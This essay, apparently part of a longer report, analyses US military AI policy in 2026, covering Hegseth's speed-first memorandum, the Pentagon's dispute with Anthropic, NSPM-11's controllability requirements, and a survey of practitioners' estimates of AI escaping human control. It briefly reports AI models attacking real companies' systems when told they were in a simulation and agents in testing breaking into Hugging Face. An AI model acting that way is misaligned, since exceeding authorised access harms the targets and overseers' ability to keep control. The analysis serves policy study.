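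The rest of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, which Todd's scores don't test. Company leaders who predicted revenue correctly may have understood their customers well but still know little about controlling a superintelligence. The institute's earlier tournament also found almost no link between accuracy and worry about extinction.

Todd's results weaken the case of sceptics who relied on slow technical progress more than that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who relied on slow adoption. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be in doubt if companies began to hand AI research over to machines.

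## The Pentagon's answer in 2026

Like AI companies, the Pentagon is handing more of its work to machines. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. That spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot. In June, President Trump ordered that all AI used for national security be controllable, but in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed the warnings of extinction.

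### "Speed wins"

In his National Security Strategy of December 2025, Trump named AI among the fields in which he wanted American technology and standards to lead the world. Hegseth turned this ambition into orders on 9 January, when he signed a six-page memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also called itself since September 2025. He described military AI as a race and told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told officials to accept that "not moving fast enough" was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

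Hegseth did not define imperfect alignment, and he may have meant only that chatbots sometimes misunderstand what people want. But he applied the rule to all seven of the memorandum's "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Although an assistant that spoils one summary in fifty can still save a staff officer a lot of time, a misaligned agent in the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) could do far more harm.

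Whether speed is worth the risk depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Suppose three more months of testing would raise the chance of losing a war by 2 percentage points, and skipping the tests would create a 0.5% chance of a disaster caused by misaligned AI. If the disaster would be about as bad as losing the war, the Pentagon should skip the tests. If it would be ten times as bad, skipping them is like accepting a 5% chance of losing the war to avoid a 2% chance. These numbers are invented, and Hegseth gave none, but his rule cannot be right for every possible disaster.

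He backed the rule with specific orders:

- The forces must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in law.
- Budget officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.
- Contracts for AI must allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of it.

The first two orders put pressure on testing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that Hegseth, in a speech that month, listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department now treated as "operational risks". Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complained that he was measuring success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because he also asked for measures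 of how much each system helped with missions, though not of how often it failed.

Another of the seven projects, Ender's Foundry, is for AI-driven combat simulations. Its name presumably comes from *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy wipes out an alien species while believing he is playing a training game. That summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real companies' systems after it told them they were in a simulation.

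American intelligence agencies were more cautious in a report quoted in *Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability*. They called AI the defining technology of the century, but wrote that its uses in intelligence required careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy before they are broadly deployed". It would be hard to follow that advice and also deploy every new model within a month.

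### The fight with Anthropic

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" made public a long-running disagreement with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These and most other details of the dispute come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

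In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not address.

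Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

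Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

Michael had argued for the designation in a four-page memo, saying that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the Pentagon would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If they did say this, commanders had good reason to object, since a unit under attack cannot wait for a company's approval.

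The evidence for sabotage was much weaker. A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, so a copy installed by the Pentagon or a contractor does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot alter that copy, shut it down or see what the military asks it, and the government did not dispute this in court. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. JASON had warned in 2017 that nobody could fully predict how neural networks would behave, and the Pentagon was now using that unpredictability against one supplier while still buying from others.

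Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under one of them. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

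On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail.

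Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), the legal writer Samuel Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory might come too late to restore much of Anthropic's Pentagon business. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month.

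### What the dispute has to do with extinction

Most of the dispute is about authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the unanswered question is whether the laboratory, the president, the courts or Congress may set the limits on military AI. Hegseth's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may refuse to supply a product for a job it cannot do safely.

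The dispute is poor evidence of how seriously the Pentagon or the courts take existential risk, because neither side's argument depends on whether AI could kill everyone. A person could side with Anthropic because Claude makes mistakes and autonomous weapons kill people, even if they thought the fear of extinction was absurd. People who share that fear could also side with Hegseth because they do not want a few executives to control the most powerful technology in the world.

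It does bear on loss of control. The scientists fear an AI system that nobody can switch off, while Katsas was worried about one that might switch itself off. Loosening a model's safeguards makes unwanted refusals less likely but harmful obedience more likely. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. An army that has the same trouble in combat will want looser safeguards, even if it would be safer in the long run to find out why the model refused.

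The other connection is through incentives. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Hegseth had told Amodei that none of the Pentagon's many other suppliers had ever raised such concerns. If one of them discovers that its model is too unreliable for some military use, it has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars not to say so.

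### Two June directives

While the lawsuits continued, Trump issued two directives that covered dangerous AI more fully. He signed the first, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June. According to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), the order gave officials 60 days to set up a system for testing frontier models. These officials included the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon.

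1. They develop a way to measure how good an AI model is at hacking.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of such a model can submit it to the government for review before releasing it to the public.
4. If the reviewers find flaws, the developer can repair them before release.

The third step is voluntary, so a company in a hurry can skip it. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Michael Klare traces the order partly to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had found to be very good at spotting flaws in computer code. Criminals or hostile governments could use such a model to break into important systems, and Chinese companies might soon have their own.

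The tests would help against an AI system that escapes control, because such a system would need to hack well to spread and survive. But hacking skill is part of only one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control. The order's threshold does not depend on whether a model tends to use its hacking skill against its operators' wishes. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum had called for a wider range of tests.

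A review before public release can also come too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. If a model could escape from a laboratory, the government would need to examine the laboratory's precautions before the company tests it.

Trump's second directive, signed on 5 June, replaced the Biden memorandum. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He also required that all the AI they adopt have four qualities:

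| Quality | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not intended for |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives |
| Controllable | People can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary |

A steerable system is very close to what researchers call an aligned one. So in June the president demanded something that nobody can yet guarantee, and that his defence secretary had told the Pentagon in January not to wait for. Depending on how strictly officials read the definition, they could reject every frontier model on the market or accept any model that follows instructions most of the time.

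Trump told agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities, but did not say how much to spend. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, and told him to review it every year as AI improves. JASON's 2017 advice had not included a similar provision for review.

NSPM-11 also has a rule that grew out of the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind, but it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault cannot shut down the military's copies without approval. The Pentagon therefore needs people who can recognise a misaligned system and stop it themselves.

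Trump's definition of "AI incident response" may not prepare them well for that. It covers worsening performance, lost or leaked data, technical malfunctions and hostile attacks. The machines in Norbert Wiener's bottle factory performed superbly and had none of these problems, but they had the wrong goal.

Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and so appears to have also cancelled a framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from nuclear decisions. This was probably a side effect, since the United States had repeated its promise to other governments to keep people in those decisions only the month before, and Congress's policy statement in section 1638 remains in law. Still, the cancellation removed one of the few documents that instructed American officials to keep that promise.

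Analysts drew opposite conclusions from NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from careful governance to fast adoption, whereas Klare thought the administration was becoming more cautious. They were comparing the memorandum with different policies, since it puts more weight on speed than Biden's did but has more safeguards than Trump's earlier orders. Klare thought that evidence of "rogue behavior" by advanced models had helped change the administration's mind. If so, some of the scientists' evidence was affecting national security policy before the summer's break-ins.

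### The "doom loop" and its critics

Michael replied to the extinction warnings on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. "It's easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop", he told a defence industry conference in Washington. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that he grouped the fear of extinction with fears of mass unemployment, data centres and change in general, which he thought had all come together "in one well-written tweet".

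He said the dangers were manageable because the free market would reduce them and because companies would cooperate with each other and with the government.

A company whose AI deletes its customers' files will lose customers, which is why Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail at small jobs first. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would harm everyone. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could gain $100 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss to its shareholders is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so on purely financial grounds the company should release the model, even though the expected number of deaths is 80 million.

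Cooperation is a better answer, and the June order provides a framework for it. But the companies taking part would be the ones that Coxon accused of racing, and the order lets them decline. Michael did not address Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, or explain why he thought another company would have one.

Michael was not a neutral judge, since he had led the Pentagon's push to adopt AI and had spent months arguing with Anthropic. Yet in March he had called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that they might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He took these dangers seriously when he could attribute them to a hostile company. Like the British defence ministry in 2022, he seems to have thought AI was dangerous mainly in the wrong hands.

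Some senior officers have expressed more concern, though about different dangers. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August that AI let his forces carry out missions that were impossible years ago. But he warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were making military and civilian leaders doubt what was true. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that he thought this made a major conflict more likely. Of the four routes to disaster, his warning is closest to AI-driven war.

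A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in its lawsuit in Washington, but that case is about the treatment of a supplier. Retired Admiral Mike Mullen went much further when he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

### A new name and new organisations

On 29 September Trump signed the order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's official term for AI. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the White House announced an accord with the AI industry the same day, and Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Michael helps lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", and the Pentagon has renamed its AI office. Hegseth is also planning an "Autonomous Warfare Command".

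The name change does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe and may make that risk harder to discuss, because an officer who wants to write about machines far more capable than people will have to explain that this is a different subject.

A command could matter more because it has a commander, a staff and usually a budget. A commander responsible only for autonomous warfare would be a natural choice to write a plan for autonomous systems that stop obeying orders, a task the Pentagon has never publicly given to anyone. But commanders tend to succeed by showing what their forces can do, and this one would serve under a defence secretary who measures how quickly the forces adopt AI.

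The 2 June order does more to prevent a catastrophe than the other measures Trump and Hegseth took in 2026, because better network defences and tests of hacking ability would help against a criminal, a foreign army or an escaped AI. NSPM-11 speeds up AI adoption and sets safety conditions for it, while Hegseth's January memorandum is almost entirely about speed.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an alarming intelligence report circulated across the US military. A Chinese ship in the Middle East was supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September, and other news organisations summarised their findings. The events seem to have happened in this order:

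1. An analyst at Special Operations Command, the organisation that Bradley leads, used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo.
2. The analyst wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components, and the claim went into a report.
3. Other parts of the military received the report and took it seriously.
4. American forces prepared to intercept the ship and board it.
5. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin.

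CNN relied on four anonymous sources familiar with the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story may therefore contain errors, and people who leak such stories often have a motive, such as slowing a policy they dislike. But four sources are more credible than one, and the story includes a specific command, place and time.

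A human was in the loop at every step. The analyst chose to use the chatbot and to believe it, other people passed the report on, and commanders prepared the operation. None of them broke the promise to keep people in charge of military decisions. The danger was that a machine shaped what people believed, and they made a reasonable decision based on a falsehood. The promises about nuclear weapons cover this danger with the word "informing".

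Readers of a written report also may not know that some of it came from a chatbot. The analyst who used the chatbot knows that it may have made something up, but a commander several offices away sees only an official document. If three offices repeat a made-up claim in their own briefings, it can look as though three sources have confirmed it.

Rapid adoption creates more opportunities for such mistakes. Hegseth wants to give all three million of the Pentagon's military and civilian staff access to AI models. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of them each wrote one AI-assisted report a week, they would produce 30,000 reports. If only one in 10,000 contained a serious falsehood that nobody caught, there would still be three such reports every week. Most would do little harm, because few reports lead to military operations, but careful checking of each report may still not be enough.

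### Is this the nearer danger?

The journalist Sam Biddle thinks the ship incident shows that people are worrying about the wrong thing. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), published in The Intercept ten days after CNN's story, he complained that politicians and the press were fascinated by the idea of AI with bad intentions, while a language model under direct human supervision had almost misled the United States into a confrontation with another nuclear power. He found the accounts of how AI might exterminate humanity vague, whereas this danger had already arisen. Officials also warned that further mishaps could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

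The incident required a plausible error, a busy analyst and a military on the alert but, as Biddle rightly says, no new inventions or superintelligence. Each of those three conditions will occur again, and a government can address them now, for instance by requiring analysts to label claims that came from AI and check them against the original intelligence.

He went too far when he wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding a ship is several steps away from nuclear war. In 1993, American officials accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. If a boarding in 2026 had a 5% chance of leading to a war, and such a war had a 2% chance of becoming nuclear, the chance of a nuclear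 war would be 0.1%. That would be a shocking risk to run because of a chatbot's mistake, but RAND's researchers thought even a full nuclear war would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

The *Yinhe* incident also shows that intelligence agencies made such mistakes without AI. CNN's report does not establish that AI makes them more common, since a good model might also catch errors that a tired analyst would miss. Nobody outside the government can compare error rates with and without AI.

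The ship incident makes the scientists' fears easier to take seriously. If an accidental falsehood from a chatbot can almost lead American forces to board a Chinese ship, a deliberate one from a misaligned system could do the same. The same weakness in checking intelligence exposes the armed forces to both rogue AI and military mistakes, which Biddle treated as competing explanations of where the danger lies.

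Some precautions against the nearer danger would therefore also reduce the more distant one. Labels, logs and independent checks of AI-written intelligence would help whether a falsehood came from an error, an enemy or the model itself. They would also take time, and Hegseth told the Pentagon that delay was what it could least tolerate.

### The six questions in 2026

The Pentagon answers most of the six questions better than it did in the years after the JASON study, but its answers on the permanent loss of human control are still thin.

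| Question | The Pentagon in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do they name it? | Hegseth mentioned misalignment and Michael mentioned extinction, but both played down the danger |
| Do they assess it? | The NSA has a role in testing models' hacking abilities. Congress has ordered a report on more advanced AI by 31 January 2027 |
| Is someone responsible? | A steering committee has to write policy on AI more advanced than any that exists. No military office is publicly known to be in charge of responding to a loss of control |
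| Do they pay for work on it? | Trump made research on controllable AI a priority, but named no sum |
| Do they rehearse it? | No military exercise is publicly known |
| Do they limit themselves? | On nuclear launch. For other uses, Hegseth wants AI without any limits except those in law |

In 2017, the Pentagon's JASON advisers considered claims about existential risk uninformed because they expected AI to stay narrow. The biggest change since then is that Hegseth does not expect it to stay narrow, and his strategy depends on models becoming "smarter and more robust every day". He accepts the risk of misalignment because he thinks losing the race would be worse. His position is more serious than JASON's, but it needs stronger evidence because it means knowingly using systems that may have the wrong goals.

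The Pentagon could do more to rehearse losing control of AI without changing that policy. Under Hegseth's requirement, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI risk losing funding. An exercise in which the AI stops obeying its operators would meet that requirement just as well as one in which the AI works.

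## What American national security practitioners believe

Hegseth's orders show what the Pentagon wants its staff to do with AI, but not what they privately think of it. The best evidence of their views is a survey that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published on 2 September 2026. They promised confidentiality to 111 people, most of whom had worked for the US government, and asked them more than 70 questions.

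### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and paid each person $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen of the 111 participants answered in an interview instead of online.

Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors from the National Security Council. Among those with government service, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the president's executive office. The Pentagon group was about 45 people, or two in five of all respondents. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a summary of the survey on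 the news site Nextgov, overstated that share as nearly half.

Many of the 111 were not military planners in the strict sense. More than half listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 35% listed defence, command and control, or weapons. The published report has no separate results for people from the Pentagon, so it is unclear whether they were more or less worried than the diplomats.

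### AGI by 2032, and a split over control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. They asked respondents by what year the chance of such systems would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answer was 2032 for 50% and 2040 for 90%. Respondents typically expected superintelligence about five years after AGI, though twenty said it would never arrive.

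That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave median dates for AGI that were 15 to 18 years later than these. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their respondents' dates were close to those of professional forecasters, but one of the two forecasts they cited is for the first "weakly general" AI, a lower standard.

Some respondents were not used to making such forecasts. Nineteen, or about one in six, gave their three years in an impossible order, such as a 50% chance by 2035 but only a 10% chance by 2040. Two had apparently just reversed the list. For the other 17, the survey team kept only the middle date.

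Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. But answers clustered towards the two ends, with a quarter of respondents at 15% or less and another quarter at 75% or more, so few gave an answer close to the median.

The Institute for Security and Technology has itself misreported this result. Its press release stated that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but the 33% is a probability, not a share of respondents. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. Someone who gives a 33% chance thinks it is twice as likely not to happen.

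It is also unclear how bad an event respondents had in mind. The full report refers to AI operating "outside human control", while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July arguably meet the first description but fall far short of the second. Some of the gap between the two camps may therefore come from differing definitions.

### Who thinks the risk is already too high

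The survey was part of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, a project inspired by Arthur Compton's limit on the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The institute asked practitioners how likely they thought a disaster was and how much risk they would accept. The survey's most quoted finding, that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, came from comparing these two answers.

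1. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. In all, 26% gave at least 10%, and 40% gave at least 5%.
2. They then gave the highest risk of catastrophe they thought society should tolerate for the sake of leading in AI, with the wealth and power that would bring. The limit was below 1% for 35% of them and at least 5% for 26%, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to set one.
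3. The survey team compared the two answers of the 56 people who had given a definite range both times.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The 61% is the sum of the first two rows. One heading in the report's appendix reads "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold", but only 45% did. The nine people in the middle row chose the same range for both questions, so they could be on either side of their limit. For example, a respondent who chose "1% to 5%" both times might have meant a risk of 1% and a limit of 4%, or the reverse. The report also describes the second question both as the most risk society should accept and as the level at which pursuing AI leadership would become unacceptable. Those nine might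 still be within their limit under the first description, but they have reached it under the second.

The 56 are only half of the sample, and the 25 who were clearly above their limit are less than a quarter of it. Even if the 56 had been randomly selected from all practitioners, the 61% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points, which is too wide to firmly establish a majority.

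A respondent's estimate of the risk can be low and still exceed the limit they would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and would accept 0.5% counts the same as someone who puts it at 40% and would accept 20%. Since more than a third of respondents set their limit below 1%, the 61% probably reflects low tolerance for risk as much as high estimates of it.

These people do not necessarily want the United States to stop, either. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. They may think that China would create much of the danger anyway. Suppose the risk is 4% if America races and 3.5% if it holds back. America's decision then changes the risk by only half a percentage point, but the survey would compare the whole 4% with the person's limit.

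Still, respondents seemed to have little enthusiasm for Hegseth's rule that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Only 2% wanted to strongly prioritise speed, while 12% wanted to strongly prioritise safety. Just 10% chose highly autonomous, general-purpose systems as the kind of AI the country should develop first. AI agents built on frontier models are becoming more autonomous and general-purpose.

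### Enemies first, then machines

Each respondent ranked three threats from AI to US national security. Among them, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%. This order is to be expected from a profession that usually starts with an opponent, but it is more surprising that about two in five chose the gradual loss of agency, which requires no opponent.

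The ranking of military risks was different. The top concern was that AI would speed up operations until people could no longer command them. 62% placed this among their three most serious risks, and Norbert Wiener had the same worry in 1960. Weapons that kill without human authorisation ranked second, and the fear that an adversary's AI would erode American superiority ranked third.

Respondents also chose which uses of AI they would forbid in order to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

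| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control NC3 systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

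The last two are close to the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop from its Pentagon contract. A majority of these practitioners agreed with the company on both, though support was much lower than for the nuclear limits. The survey began two months after Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic, so most respondents had probably heard of the dispute, and some may have been taking sides in it.

The 42 people who answered a separate set of questions on nuclear weapons were wary of using AI even in the steps before a launch decision. Half thought the risks of bringing current or near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) outweighed the benefits, and 21% took a positive view. Their most common fears were that AI would give wrong or ambiguous recommendations and that people under time pressure would rely on it too much. For each of these fears, 62% put it in their top three.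 Several said they might trust a program whose reasoning engineers could trace, but not a language model whose every statement would need checking during a crisis. Others worried that a weaker nuclear state would build an AI version of Russia's "Dead Hand" and that it would malfunction.

These are all fears of accidents, like those in the governments' own statements on nuclear launch. The practitioners had little confidence that anyone was ready for such accidents, and almost none thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

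A smaller group of 25, mostly specialists in weapons of mass destruction, answered questions about chemical and biological weapons. A third of them thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. They disagreed about how much a design would help an attacker. One respondent called designing pathogens "neat and exciting and scary" but thought growing, storing and spreading them mattered far more.

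### A warning that nobody is ready to act on

Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, 5% were very confident and 39% were sceptical. Many doubted that a warning would help. In their written answers, they described a government with no threshold or procedure for making decisions in response to signs of danger. One wrote that "there will be signals", but that the question was whether officials were "sufficiently prepared for the larger event".

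They blamed this partly on a lack of expertise. Respondents rated testing and evaluation as the most effective protection against catastrophe, but complained that the government could not test AI models properly without relying on the companies that sell them. Cybersecurity Dive listed this dependence among the survey's key findings, along with the fear that companies would use it to shape the rules they have to follow.

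The 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident that the operators could, and 28% were somewhat confident. About a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the operators had set the system up.

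The survey's foreword is by Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They wrote that practitioners had largely reached the right conclusion about AI, but that this had not been enough to make their institutions act.

Foreign policy experts are just as pessimistic about governments. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that only 5% of respondents to a Council on Foreign Relations survey expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Respondents also saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Washington proposed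 that the two governments report AI incidents to each other, which is consistent with those expectations.

### The dissenters on AGI

Several respondents objected to planning around AGI at all. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Another argued that the armed forces could improve their AI without taking a view on whether AGI was likely. Others suspected that companies kept changing the definition of AGI to attract investment, or thought the government was greatly overestimating what it would gain from current AI.

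They have a point, because an officer can test a drone, keep records of what an AI agent does and insist on an off switch without knowing when AGI will arrive. The term is also vague enough that two officials can agree on a date for AGI while expecting different machines. But a planner still needs some idea of what future systems will be able to do, because software that can break into networks and copy itself calls for different precautions from software that misreads satellite photographs.

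Planners could avoid most of the argument over AGI by preparing for particular AI abilities instead. Tkeshelashvili proposed something similar when the survey came out, asking which "specific, well-defined capability thresholds" society should watch for. Believers in AGI and sceptics would understand a threshold such as "can rent computers and run copies of itself without help" in the same way.

### Why their numbers cannot be set against the scientists'

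A careless reader could conclude from these results that security practitioners are either much more or much less worried than AI researchers, depending on which figures are compared. The practitioners' 33% for loss of control is more than three times the researchers' 10% for disaster through inability to control AI. But most practitioners put the chance of extinction below 1%, while the researchers' median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%.

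| Group | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners, 2026 | AI operates outside human control | 10 years | Median 33% |
| Practitioners, 2026 | AI kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of them gave 10% or more |
| Practitioners, 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 50 years | Most gave less than 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10% |
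| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | Median 5% |

The first comparison fails because the practitioners could count a loss of control that harmed nobody, while the researchers' 10% covered only extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. In the second, the researchers' estimate covered twice as many years and could include futures in which people survive without power. If their 5% were spread evenly over the century, about 2.5% would fall in the first fifty years. An unknown part of that would be disempowerment, so the share left for extinction could be well above or well below 1%. The surveys were also two and a half years apart, and AI improved a great deal in between.

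The two groups' views on the pace of development are a little easier to compare. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Among the practitioners, 32% leaned towards safety over speed and 38% wanted a balance. Researchers may therefore be more willing to slow development, but leaning towards safety is a milder position than stopping, and some of the practitioners who wanted a balance might also accept a slower pace.

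### How far to trust the survey

The survey's biggest weakness is how the institute found its respondents. People who think AI matters are more likely to know the staff of an institute that studies it and to spend 50 minutes on its questionnaire. In this sample, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officers who have never thought much about AI are nearly absent, though they may well be the majority in the armed forces. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not claim to represent the whole profession. Everyone they surveyed was based in the United States, so the results are weak evidence about other countries.

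The survey's backer and the surveyors also had their own views on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The surveyors had argued in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make decision-makers treat it as a security priority. These views could have influenced the choice of questions. For instance, asking how much catastrophic risk society should accept assumes that AI leadership requires accepting some, which respondents may not believe.

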